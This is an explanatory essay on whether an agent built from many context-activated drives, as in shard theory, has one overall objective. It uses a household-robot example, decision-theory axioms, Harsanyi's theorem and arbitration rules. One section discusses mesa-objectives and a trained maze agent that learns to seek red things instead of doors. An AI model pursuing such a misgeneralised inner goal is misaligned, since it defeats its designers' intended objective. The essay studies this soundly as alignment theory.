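# Does an agent driven by many context-activated motivations have one overall objective?

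## What is a bundle of context-activated drives, and what would count as its single objective?

Economists and AI researchers use "agent" to mean anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, a chess program or a robot. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent has one objective, a single scale on which it compares everything it could bring about. People do not seem to fit this theory well. They have many separate motivations, and which of these affect their choices at a given moment depends a lot on the situation. Some researchers think the same is true of artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to reward. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such an agent still has one overall objective, or would come to have one, partly because they do not all mean the same thing by "objective".

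A household robot might have three learned tendencies, which push it to put stray objects away, go to its charger, and do what the people in the room would like. Each of these is a drive, meaning a learned tendency that pushes an agent's choices towards some kind of outcome when the situation activates it. A drive's activation weight is how much it counts in the decision at hand. A bundle is the whole collection of drives, with no master goal above them.

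Suppose toys lie on the floor, and the robot can tidy them, charge, or fetch tea for a guest. Each drive gives 10 points to its favoured action and none to the others. The tidying drive has weight 1 when clutter is in view. The battery drive has weight 0.2 when the battery is at 80% and weight 2 when it is at 10%. The drive to please has weight 1.5 when a guest is in the room and 0 when the house is empty. For each action, the robot multiplies each drive's points by its weight and adds the results, then takes the action with the highest total.

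| Situation | Tidy | Charge | Fetch tea | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, battery at 80% | 10 | 2 | 0 | tidies |
| Guest present, battery at 80% | 10 | 2 | 15 | fetches tea |
| Guest present, battery at 10% | 10 | 20 | 15 | charges |

Only the weights differ from row to row. Adding up points is one of several arbitration rules, used here because the sums are easy. Someone who watched the robot for a day would see sensible behaviour and might well ask what its ultimate goal is, but it is not obvious that the question has an answer.

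### Where a bundle might come from

The best-known account of how learning could produce a bundle is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. "Shard" is the theory's word for a drive. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), uses friendship as its example. A person tells a joke, the friend smiles, and the smile activates the person's reward circuitry. Credit assignment, the process by which a learner selects which earlier computations to reinforce, then strengthens the thoughts that came just before, such as the decision to see the friend or tell the joke. This makes those thoughts more likely in similar situations. After enough smiles, the person has what could be called a friendship shard.

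Simple shards can also link up. *Shard Theory*, David Udell's overview from the same year, describes a baby with a computation that makes it reach for a bright red disc in the middle of its visual field. The disc is a lollipop, so reaching for it leads to reward. If loud crying happens to bring a lollipop close enough to trigger the reaching, credit assignment reinforces the crying along with the eating, and the baby now has a routine that starts before any lollipop is in sight.

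Lawrence Chan, who writes as LawrenceC, condensed the theory into nine theses in December 2022. He defines shards as "contextually activated computations that influence decisions and are downstream of historical reinforcement events". If the manufacturer had built in a reflex that stops the robot at the top of the stairs, the reflex would influence the robot's behaviour, but the last clause of the definition would exclude it because no reward ever shaped it.

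According to LawrenceC, shard theorists expect most shards to be about things in the agent's model of the world, such as juice, rather than the taste of juice or the reward signal. On this view, if the robot's trainers reward it for tidy rooms, the reward strengthens whatever the robot was computing about toys and boxes at the time, which produces a drive to put toys in boxes. LawrenceC agrees that a trained agent need not pursue reward, but he thinks shard theorists overplay the point. As training covers more tasks, fewer stand-ins for reward keep matching it, and he expects selection to favour agents that pursue something very close to reward.

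A shard is also simpler than an agent. In what LawrenceC calls subagent models, each part of the mind maximises its own utility function. Shards, by default, do no planning or search. They influence a common planner in ways that worked before, which the theory's proponents describe as making "bids". LawrenceC could find no specific claim about what form a bid takes, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine into an action. Nor could he find a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for locating shards in a given agent, and he was not convinced that shards are the right level of analysis. These gaps matter for the question of a single objective, because in the robot's case the answer depended entirely on the weights and how they were added up.

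Shard theory also uses the word "value" broadly. In CHAI's summary, human values are contextually activated influences on decision-making. By that definition, the pull of a doughnut on the kitchen counter is a value, just as loyalty to a friend is. In ordinary speech, a value is more like something a person would stand by on reflection. So a shard theorist's claim that someone has hundreds of values is weaker than it sounds, and it does not by itself conflict with the idea that the same person has one considered view of what matters.

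Pope and Turner presented this as a theory of human values, and others then applied it to machines, though LawrenceC counts an essay of Turner's about reward in artificial agents as probably the first real shard theory post. In a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss how to get AI systems to pursue intended goals, Udell and Noosphere89 describe a research programme on how the details of training shape the values that reinforcement-learning agents acquire. They attribute shards to both biological and artificial networks. LawrenceC notes that the theory could fit machines better than people, since artificial networks start out with less built in. LawrenceC also cites the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who argues that the high heritability of many human values contradicts the theory's core. If Miller is right, the theory could still hold for machines, even though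 it would be wrong about the human values that inspired it.

### The goal inside the system

Before shard theory, people usually described a trained system's goals in terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Hubinger and colleagues treat training as a search through possible settings of a network, which the training procedure improves according to a criterion called the base objective. The trained network may occasionally run a search too, say over possible plans, and pick the plan that scores best by a criterion represented inside the network. They call this inner criterion the mesa-objective.

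The base objective and the mesa-objective can differ. In one example, designers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to reach doors, but it might equally learn to reach red things, and nobody would notice the difference until they put it in a maze with blue doors and a red object that is not a door. If the agent then reliably heads for the red object, its mesa-objective is to reach something red, even though its designers trained it to reach doors.

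The notion of a single objective is clear for a system with one stored goal. In principle, one could inspect the system and find the criterion that its search uses, and that criterion would be its objective.

A single objective is much harder to identify in a bundle of drives. Suppose first that the robot's drives are plain reflexes: see toy, grab toy. The robot then doesn't search through options, so it has no mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues accept this consequence, because they define an optimiser by its internal structure. On their definition, a bottle cap is not optimising for anything, however well it keeps water in a bottle. They do allow that any system has a *behavioural objective*, the goal that a perfect method of inferring goals from behaviour would recover. But they add that for a bottle cap or a brick this may be only "1 if it does what it in fact does, 0 otherwise",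 which is uninformative.

Suppose instead that the drives feed a planner, as shard theorists propose. The planner does have a criterion. With the house empty and the battery at 80%, it ranks plans by 1 × tidiness + 0.2 × charge. When a guest walks in, the criterion gains a term, 1.5 × approval. The 2019 definition of a mesa-objective, whatever criterion the system is using to select between its possible outputs, fits both the formula in force at the moment and the larger rule that produces a formula for each situation. Giving each drive its own mesa-objective does not resolve this ambiguity, since Hubinger and colleagues warn that a mesa-optimiser is the network as a whole and not some subagent within it.

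They acknowledge this gap in a footnote. They assume that search brings enough structure to make coherent objectives likely, and they call this assumption reasonable, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

### One scale for everything

Decision theorists start instead from choices. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Most real choices involve risk, so the theory also covers gambles. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

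Suppose the robot's utility is 10 for a clear floor, 6 for a half-clear floor and 0 for running flat in the hallway. It has cleared half the floor and its battery is low. Stopping to charge yields 6 for certain. If carrying on means a 70% chance of finishing and a 30% chance of running flat, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the robot should carry on. If the chance of finishing is 50%, the expected utility of carrying on is 5, so the robot should go and charge.

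In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such numbers can be derived from an agent's preferences alone if those preferences meet certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four such conditions, or axioms.

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Ties count; having no view does not.
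- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B. For the robot, the half-clear floor matches a gamble with a 60% chance of a clear floor and a 40% chance of running flat.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into two others, with the same probability, leaves their order unchanged. If the robot prefers a clear floor to a half-clear one, it still prefers to aim for the clear floor when there is a 50% chance that its owner will come home and switch it off whichever it aims for.

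An agent whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks gambles as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. In a forum post on the axioms, Abram Demski describes this idea of rationality as best-average-case decision making. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The robot's utilities of 10, 6 and 0 could be replaced by 120, 80 and 20 without changing its preferences.

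The theorem's "as if" leaves open whether utility measures anything real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes realists, who think it measures something real, such as strength of desire, from formalists, who think it is only a convenient way to represent preferences.

There is a similar split over what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, not merely a disposition to choose. In a bundle of drives, it is hard to say whose judgement that would be or where to look for it. The robot certainly has dispositions to choose, but they fit one function only if they meet certain conditions. One of these is completeness, which many philosophers deny that a rational agent must satisfy.

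### Three things "one objective" can mean

The interview series AXRP (2023) billed its episode with Pope as being about whether superhuman AI would look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or more like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". An agent could be both, with many context-activated desires in its machinery and choices that perfectly maximise one utility function. Saying that an agent "has one objective" can mean that a goal is represented inside the system. It can also mean that the agent has an effective objective, which is one function over outcomes that the whole agent's choices maximise, whether or not the agent represents it. Or it can be a forecast about the goal the agent would settle on after more training, or after thinking its motivations over.

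Small changes to the robot are enough to pull these apart.

Suppose the robot is first built from three rules in a fixed order. If its battery is below 15%, it goes to the charger; otherwise, if someone has made a request, it carries out the request; otherwise, it puts away the nearest stray object. An observer could write a function that awards 4 points for recharging a low battery, 2 for meeting a request and 1 for putting an object away, and the robot would always take the highest-scoring action open to it. So its choices have an effective objective, and quite an informative one, unlike the brick's. But the robot contains only the three rules, and it doesn't store points, compare outcomes or search through options.

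A second version of the robot has a real planner and a stored goal, a clear floor by six o'clock, but its drive to please bypasses the planner and responds to voices. A radio in the kitchen draws it away from its work to stand beside the worktop, awaiting instructions. The robot chooses a clear floor over standing in the kitchen when the radio is off and the reverse when it is on, although the radio doesn't change what either outcome is worth. No single function over those two outcomes yields both choices, unless the sound of the radio counts as part of the outcome, which creates problems of its own. This robot has a represented goal but, on the natural way of describing its options, no effective objective. Together, the two designs support both halves of the 2019 footnote as a matter of logic. Choices can fit one objective without any search, and searching for ways to reach a stored goal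 does not guarantee that they will. Which design real training tends to produce is an empirical question, and these toy examples are not evidence about it.

The goal we forecast an agent would settle on can differ from both the goal it stores and the goal that describes its choices. The robot in the table tidies empty rooms that nobody will see for a week. If a family rewarded it only when someone was pleased, it might in time tidy only as a means to approval, and approval would then be the goal it settled on. But the robot stores no such goal today, and approval does not describe its current choices, because a robot seeking approval would leave the empty rooms alone. If the family instead rewarded it only for tidy rooms, the same robot might come to see to its guests mainly to get them out of the way. LawrenceC reports that shard theorists expect an agent's final values to depend heavily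 on the path its training takes. If they are right, "the goal it would settle on" is indefinite until one specifies the further training. The same is true of reflection, and people also disagree about whether an agent that examined its drives would merge them at all.

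## When can the bundle's choices be described as maximising one function?

The household robot's way of choosing can be written as a formula. Let c be the context, x an option, uᵢ(x) the score of x on drive i, and wᵢ(c) that drive's activation weight in the context. The agent picks the option with the highest value of

w₁(c) × u₁(x) + w₂(c) × u₂(x) + …

This is the weighted-sum model. Other arbitration rules exist, but this one makes it easy to work out when a bundle has an effective objective.

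Only the ratios between the weights affect the robot's choices. Suppose the tidying drive has weight 1 and the battery drive weight 2 in the morning, and both weights triple in the evening. Every option's total also triples, so the robot makes the same choices, and the function u(tidy) + 2 × u(battery) describes them all day. If the weights keep the same ratios in every context, the bundle has one effective objective, which can be written using the weights from any context.

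If the ratios change, the robot's ranking of options generally changes too. The change can go unnoticed while the drives agree, as when every toy the robot puts away also pleases its guest. Gambles tend to reveal it. Suppose tidying and charging are each worth 10 points to their own drive and nothing to the other. With both weights at 1, the robot prefers tidying for certain to a 90% chance of reaching the charger, by 10 to 9. If the battery drive's weight rises to 1.2, it prefers the 90% chance, by 10.8 to 10.

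### Counting the context as part of the outcome

We can still write a single function for a bundle whose ratios change if we include the context in the description of each outcome, so that "tea fetched" becomes "tea fetched with a guest in the room". Let U(x, c) be the weighted total for option x, using the weights for context c. In every context, the robot takes the option with the highest U, so it maximises one function of the outcome and the context.

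Sometimes it is right to split an outcome by its context. Tea brought to a guest and tea brought to an empty room are different outcomes, and nobody would call the robot inconsistent for preferring the first. But the same move can make any behaviour look consistent. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences form a circle, which violates transitivity. Maurice replies that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering makes him look like a coward, while staying home when he could have gone to Rome does not, so they are different outcomes. He now has four outcomes in a consistent order, with the innocent kind of staying home at the top and the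 cowardly kind at the bottom. If people may split outcomes whenever they like, transitivity never rules anything out, which Broome calls the emptiness problem.

People in AI safety have raised the same point as an objection to the argument that advanced AI systems will be dangerous because they will maximise expected utility. The research group AI Impacts credits the objection to Rohin Shah, among others. Its *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which maximises the same empty function that Hubinger and colleagues offered for a brick. Its *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains more generally that any history of behaviour is consistent with a function that rates that history above all others. Because such a function always exists, its existence is no evidence that the creature,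 or a bundle of drives, has anything like a goal.

The more the function is allowed to vary with context or history, the less it helps an observer predict the agent's choices. Suppose an agent has three drives whose scores the observer already knows. If the ratios between the drives' weights are fixed, the observer can estimate the two unknown ratios from choices in a single context and then predict the agent's choices in every other context. If the ratios can differ in any way between contexts, a hundred contexts require two hundred estimates, and choices in one context don't help predict choices in another. If the function can depend on the agent's whole history, the observer can't specify it until the agent has acted.

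So "one objective" means something only if there is a limit on how finely we may describe outcomes. Broome proposes two such limits. One is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other lets us distinguish the outcomes anyway, but requires the agent to be indifferent between them unless there is a rational ground for a preference. Both limits require us to judge which preferences are rational, not just whether they are consistent. The philosopher James Dreier suggests asking Maurice whether he would rather stay home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering. If he would, he does care about what he turned down, and his preferences only looked circular.

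Mamou doesn't think Dreier's question settles the matter. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed home. Her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. But she would rather go skiing in the mountains than stay home, whatever other options she had, so she fails Dreier's test. Mamou concludes that decision theory starts from a description of the options and can't determine whether that description is legitimate.

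The description must then be settled on other grounds, some of which can be tested in an artificial agent. The robot described earlier abandons its tidying to stand in the kitchen whenever the radio is on. If it values "standing in the kitchen with the radio on" as an outcome, it should sometimes be willing to switch the radio on. If it understands the switch but never uses it, the radio looks more like a trigger than part of a goal. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, draw a similar distinction for human choosers. Facts about the context may be among the things a person cares about, or the context may change which properties of the options the person cares about. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes their model, every decision context selects the properties by which the person evaluates the alternatives. The radio test is imperfect, because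 a robot that plans poorly might value being in the kitchen with the radio on and never consider the switch, but it can still provide evidence against the redescribed function.

### Needs and cues

The weights on an agent's motivations can appear to shift even when the agent is maximising one fixed function. Suppose its utility is ln x + ln y, where x and y are its amounts of two goods and ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly as the amount grows. The marginal value of a good, meaning the value of a little more of it, is then 1/x for the first good and 1/y for the second. If the agent has 1 unit of x and 4 of y, the marginal values are 1 and 1/4, so an observer would report an "x drive" four times as strong as the "y drive". If it has 4 units of x and 1 of y, the observer would report the opposite.

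An agent's weights on two goods, x and y, can be state-dependent, meaning that they change with what it has or needs, while its objective stays the same. For example, an agent whose objective ranks holdings by the product of x and y will swap one y for one x when it has one x and four y, because 2 × 3 is more than 1 × 4. Every trade it accepts raises the product, so no series of such trades can bring it back to where it started or leave it with less of both goods.

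The robot's battery drive can work this way. Charging was worth 2 points at 80% and 20 points at 10%. Both figures follow, without any change in the drive's weight, if the robot values its battery level on a fixed curve that rises by 18 points between 10% and 80% and by another 2 between 80% and full.

Suppose an agent values its holdings of two goods at 3x + y when lamp A is lit and at x + 3y when lamp B is lit. The lamps don't affect what either good is worth, so the weights are cue-dependent. The agent starts at (4, 4). While lamp A is lit, someone offers it one unit of x in exchange for two units of y. Later, while lamp B is lit, someone offers it one unit of y in exchange for two units of x.

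| | Holdings (x, y) | Value under A: 3x + y | Value under B: x + 3y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |
| After the trade under A | (5, 2) | 17 | 11 |
| After the trade under B | (3, 3) | 12 | 12 |

Each trade was an improvement by the standard in force at the time, from 16 to 17 and then from 11 to 12. Yet together they left the agent worse off by both standards. If the lamps keep alternating and the offers stay open, the agent goes on to (2, 2) and then (1, 1), where it has too little left to make the next trade. No function of the holdings alone fits these choices. Such a function would have to rank (5, 2) above (4, 4), (3, 3) above (5, 2), and (4, 4) above (3, 3), the last because the agent values more of both goods under either lamp.

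Adding the lamp to the outcome doesn't help much. Suppose the agent wants its final holdings to score as high as possible under the lamp lit at the end. With lamp B lit, (4, 4) scores 16 and (3, 3) scores 12, so an agent with that objective would refuse the first trade if it knew B would follow A. To fit what the agent did, the function has to score each trade by the lamp lit at the time, regardless of what comes later, which makes it close to a list of the trades.

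Needs and cues are not always easy to tell apart. If lamp A meant that x was about to run short, the agent would have a reason to value x more when it saw the lamp, and the weight would not count as cue-dependent. The robot's drive to please has weight 1.5 with a guest present and 0 in an empty house, which is reasonable because there is nobody there to please. The tidying drive, which has weight 1 when clutter is in view, is less clear. If the robot remembers the toys behind a closed door, but the memory gives the drive no weight until the door opens, then the sight of the toys is acting as a cue.

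LawrenceC's definition of shards as "contextually activated computations" covers both kinds of weight. So even if shard theory is right that an agent's motivations switch on and off with the situation, we would still need to know what switches them to tell whether the agent has one effective objective.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi found conditions under which a single objective must be a fixed weighted sum. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he studied how an impartial observer should rank prospects for a group of people, and he took the answer to support utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being. The mathematics is the same if drives replace the people and the whole agent replaces the observer. The theorem has three assumptions.

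- Each drive comes with a ranking of all gambles that obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it has a utility function uᵢ.
- The whole agent's preferences obey the axioms too, so the agent has a utility function V.
- The agent respects unanimity: if two gambles are level on every drive's ranking, the agent is indifferent between them. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … plus a constant, with the same weights everywhere.

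The usual proofs are rather hard to follow, but *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an intuitive one about two people sharing fruit, which also works for the robot. Suppose the floor can be clear or cluttered and the battery full or flat. We can then compare two gambles on a coin toss.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | clear floor, full battery | cluttered floor, flat battery |
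| Apart | clear floor, flat battery | cluttered floor, full battery |

Both gambles offer a 50% chance of a clear floor, so they are level for the tidying drive. Both offer a 50% chance of a full battery, so they are level for the battery drive. By unanimity the robot is indifferent, which means that the two gambles have the same expected utility. If V is 0 for a cluttered floor with a flat battery, then

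V(clear, full) = V(clear, flat) + V(cluttered, full).

In other words, having both good things is worth exactly what each is worth alone, added together.

The other step deals with outcomes in between. If the battery stays flat, only the tidying drive is affected. Unanimity (in a version that also covers strict preference) then requires the robot to rank floors, and gambles over floors, as the tidying drive does, so V must change in proportion to that drive's utility. For example, if a clear floor alone is worth 0.7 to the robot, a full battery alone is worth 0.3, and a half-clear floor scores 0.6 on the tidying drive's scale from 0 to 1, then a half-clear floor with a full battery is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.72.

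The unanimity assumption is stronger than it looks, because it means that nothing counts for the agent except its drives. A robot that cares about a clear floor only if its battery is also full would choose the first gamble over the second, even though each drive's expected utility is the same for both. The robot still has a single objective, but that objective isn't a weighted sum of its drives' utilities, so failing to fit Harsanyi's formula doesn't show that an agent lacks one objective.

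The axioms for the whole agent can also be challenged. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention critics, including Peter Diamond, who reject the independence axiom for groups. A robot that wanted to give its drives a fair chance might strictly prefer tossing a coin between tidying and charging to doing either for certain, which an expected-utility maximiser would never do.

Under the three assumptions, though, context cannot change the weights. The agent with logarithmic utility satisfies them, since its two drives have utilities ln x and ln y and each has weight 1. Only the value of one more unit changed. For the agent with the lamps, let one drive's utility be the amount of x and the other's the amount of y. Each drive's ranking is orderly, and no single trade goes against both. The agent violates the remaining assumption, that the whole agent has one consistent ranking.

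*A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) discusses three questions about the weights that the theorem leaves open.

Under Pareto indifference alone, a drive's weight can be zero or negative, so the agent might ignore the drive or count its satisfaction as a reason against an option. A stronger condition rules out both by requiring the agent to prefer any gamble that is at least as good as another on every drive's ranking and better on at least one.

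The weights may also not be unique. If the robot's drive to please and its tidying drive score every outcome identically, weights of 2 and 1 produce the same choices as weights of 1 and 2. Ruling this out requires assuming that, for each drive, there are two gambles that get the same score as each other on every other drive but different scores on that one.

The remaining problem is that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms leave the units of utility arbitrary. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that a sum that fits the overall ranking with one choice of units will generally not fit it with another. If someone multiplies the tidying drive's utilities by ten, they must divide its weight by ten to leave the choices unchanged. A weight of 0.7 therefore means little until someone has chosen the scales. In their more general setting, d'Aspremont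 and Mongin obtain equal weights by adding an anonymity condition, under which it makes no difference who has which level of utility. This condition is attractive for people, who arguably have equal moral standing, but it is hard to see why it should hold between a battery drive and a drive to please.

The exchange rate between drives has to come from the whole agent. In the example, the weights 0.7 and 0.3 described the robot's own preferences. Someone who knew every detail of each drive separately would still have to see the robot trade one off against the other, or find the weights in its machinery, to know its single objective.

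### Drives with different predictions

Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what happens when their probabilities differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets utility 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

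Suppose Alice and Bob instruct the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an even split. But no robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after seeing the cake can carry out this plan. If Alice's share of the total weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always halves the cake. Above 2/3 it always gives Alice everything, and below 1/3 it always gives Bob everything. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of the divisions tie, but however the robot chooses between them, Alice and Bob can't both expect 27.

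Critch and Russell prove that an efficient (Pareto-optimal) robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot observed. A policy is efficient if no other policy would give one person a higher expected utility, by that person's own beliefs, without giving the other a lower one. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, and Alice gets the cake. After three such independent observations in her favour, it would be 729 to 1. Whoever predicts better gains weight relative to the other. If the two share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the robot maximises Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

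This applies to a bundle only if its drives come with their own predictions. In the version of shard theory where shards influence a common planner, they could all rely on one model of the world, so they would have no differing predictions to bet on. But a drive to avoid the stairs, learned during a month of falls, might in effect include a prediction that falling is likely. If that prediction kept failing, an efficient agent would give the drive less and less weight.

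The cake example also complicates the contrast between needs and cues. The cake's colour doesn't change what a slice is worth to either person, so it is a cue by the definition used here. Yet letting the colour decide is efficient, unlike letting the lamps decide, which was ruinous. Alice and Bob both agree in advance to let the colour decide, and their plan maximises one fixed quantity, a weighted sum of Alice's expected utility by her beliefs and Bob's by his. The trades under the lamps maximised no such quantity. So an observer who sees a cue change an agent's weights can't conclude from that alone that the agent is working against itself.

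The cake policy is still odd, because Alice and Bob's utilities add up to 30 whatever the cake's colour, while an even split would have made them add up to 40. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, cites related work to argue that such bargains give worse results for the group when the agent is better informed than the people it serves. He would rather try to unify the probabilities first.

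### Drives with different patience

Pitis's own result concerns time. In reinforcement learning, an objective usually consists of a reward for each step and a discount factor, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The reward is normally Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

Suppose two drives have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, equal weights, and the same utility for some good. To the agent as a whole, a unit of the good is worth 1 now, 0.70 after one step (the average of 0.5 and 0.9), and 0.53 after two steps (the average of 0.25 and 0.81). No single discount factor fits these values, because the first step of delay multiplies the value by 0.70, the second by about 0.76, and the third by about 0.81. The factor keeps rising towards 0.9 as the patient drive accounts for more of the remaining value.

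But tomorrow the agent will start again from 0.70. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Playing is worth 0.5 to the play drive, whose discount factor is 0.5, and working is worth 0.3 to the work drive, whose discount factor is 0.9. Pitis adds the two drives' values for each plan.

| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
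| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the weights are the same tomorrow, the agent faces the same table and plays again. It ends up playing for ever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights avoids this kind of problem in general. He adds dynamic consistency to Harsanyi's assumptions, which means that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions must match its preferences tomorrow. Together with two technical conditions, which among other things prevent the agent from ignoring any drive, these assumptions imply that the whole agent must have the same discount factor as every drive. That is impossible if the drives' discount factors differ, but if they are all the same, an ordinary reward function is enough.

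Letting the weights depend on the past solves the problem. After each step, the agent multiplies each drive's weight by that drive's discount factor. On the second day, the play drive has weight 0.5 and the work drive has weight 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more before starting work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent starts working.

This also makes one function fit by adding to the description of the situation, but the fit can be tested. The agent has to track only one extra number per drive, its weight, which follows a fixed rule. An observer who knows the starting weights and the discount factors can calculate every later weight in advance and check whether the agent behaves accordingly.

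Its drawback is that the impatient drive fades away. After ten steps, that drive's weight is about 0.3% of the patient drive's, because the agent is still acting on the preferences it had on the first day. Pitis thinks this is a strong argument against using dynamic consistency to settle long-term plans, since preferences change and later decision-makers should have a say. He suggests mixing some of the current preferences back into the weights at every step. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value occasional play in place of constant play. If it keeps 90% of the old weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. Judged by its first-day preferences, that is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for an agent that never revises its plan and 2.635 for one that starts afresh at every step.

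## How do conflicts between drives get settled?

So far the robot has settled conflicts by adding up points. Economists and computer scientists have proposed other rules, which can produce different actions from the same drives. Suppose the robot has a free evening and two active drives. It can (a) tidy until the floor is clear, which nearly empties the battery; (b) tidy for an hour and then charge; or (c) charge all evening. The tidying drive scores these options 10, 6 and 0, and the battery drive scores them 0, 5 and 8.

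| Rule | Working | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | a: 10, b: 11, c: 8 | b |
| Multiply the scores (Nash bargaining) | a: 0, b: 30, c: 0 | b |
| The active drive decides | tidying: a; battery: c | a or c, never b |
| Each drive can veto a change | every change lowers one drive's score | whatever the robot is already doing |
| The drive with the most to lose decides | tidying: 10; battery: 8 | a |

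If the active drive decides, the robot never picks b, because b doesn't score highest for either drive, even though it gives each more than half of its maximum score. If each drive can veto any change that lowers its score, the robot keeps doing whatever it is already doing. Switching away from tidying lowers the tidying drive's score, switching away from charging lowers the battery drive's, and switching away from b lowers one of the two. Vetoes of this kind also serve as a model of incomplete preferences.

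### Adding and multiplying

Adding scores runs into the same problem of arbitrary units as Harsanyi's theorem. If the tidying drive's scores were multiplied by ten, the totals would be 100, 65 and 8, and the robot would pick option a.

Multiplying avoids this problem. John Nash proposed it in 1950 as a solution to bargaining between two people. The scores they get if they fail to agree are called the disagreement point, and Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains over that point. In the table, the disagreement point is (0, 0), so each gain equals the score. Multiplying one drive's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the robot still picks b.

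But the choice depends on the disagreement point. Suppose another option, d, scores 9 for tidying and 3 for the battery. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), b beats d by 30 to 27. Now suppose the robot tidies the toys a little whenever its drives deadlock, so the disagreement point is (3, 0). The gains are then 3 and 5 from b, with a product of 15, and 6 and 3 from d, with a product of 18. The robot now prefers d, although neither option has changed.

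When gambles are allowed, the robot's choices no longer fit expected-utility maximisation. If only a and c are available, both products are zero. A fair coin toss between them gives the drives expected scores of 5 and 4, with a product of 20, so the robot would rather toss the coin than choose either a or c outright.

### Giving control to the drive with the most to lose

In *Action selection methods using reinforcement learning*, the computer scientist Mark Humphrys (1997) introduced W-learning, an algorithm for settling conflicts between selfish parts of a mind that compete to control one body. Each part, which we can treat as a drive, learns by reinforcement how much reward to expect from its own actions. Designers normally use these numbers only to find the best action. As Humphrys pointed out in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, the numbers also show how much reward a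 drive would lose if the body did something else, and so when it could accept another action with little loss.

In W-learning, each drive has a number, W, for each situation, and the drive with the highest W controls the body. When a drive loses, its W moves towards the difference between the reward it expected from the action it would have taken and the reward it got, with the value of the next situation included in both. A drive needs no information about its rivals, not even which actions they took.

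Suppose both W-values start near zero and the tidying drive starts in control. The robot does a, the battery drive gets 0 instead of the 8 it expected, and its W rises until it takes over. The robot then does c, the tidying drive gets 0 instead of the 10 it expected, and its W rises too. The two drives keep overtaking each other until the battery drive's W stops rising at 8, which leaves the tidying drive in control. The algorithm doesn't update the W of the drive in control. If it did, that W would fall towards zero, because the drive gets what it expected, and control would pass back and forth forever.

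Now suppose the charger is busy for the first hour, which rules out c. The tidying drive still favours a and would lose 4 if the robot did b. The battery drive now favours b and would lose 5 if the robot did a. The battery drive takes control, and the robot does b.

No single ranking of the options can produce both choices, because the robot must rank a above b to pick a from all three options, but b above a to pick b when only those two are available. Option c changes the choice even though the robot doesn't pick it. When c is available, the battery drive ranks it highest, which raises the tidying drive's potential loss from 4 to 10. An observer could still fit one function to both choices by treating "clear floor when I could have charged all evening" as a separate outcome, but the same method made Maurice's circular preferences look consistent.

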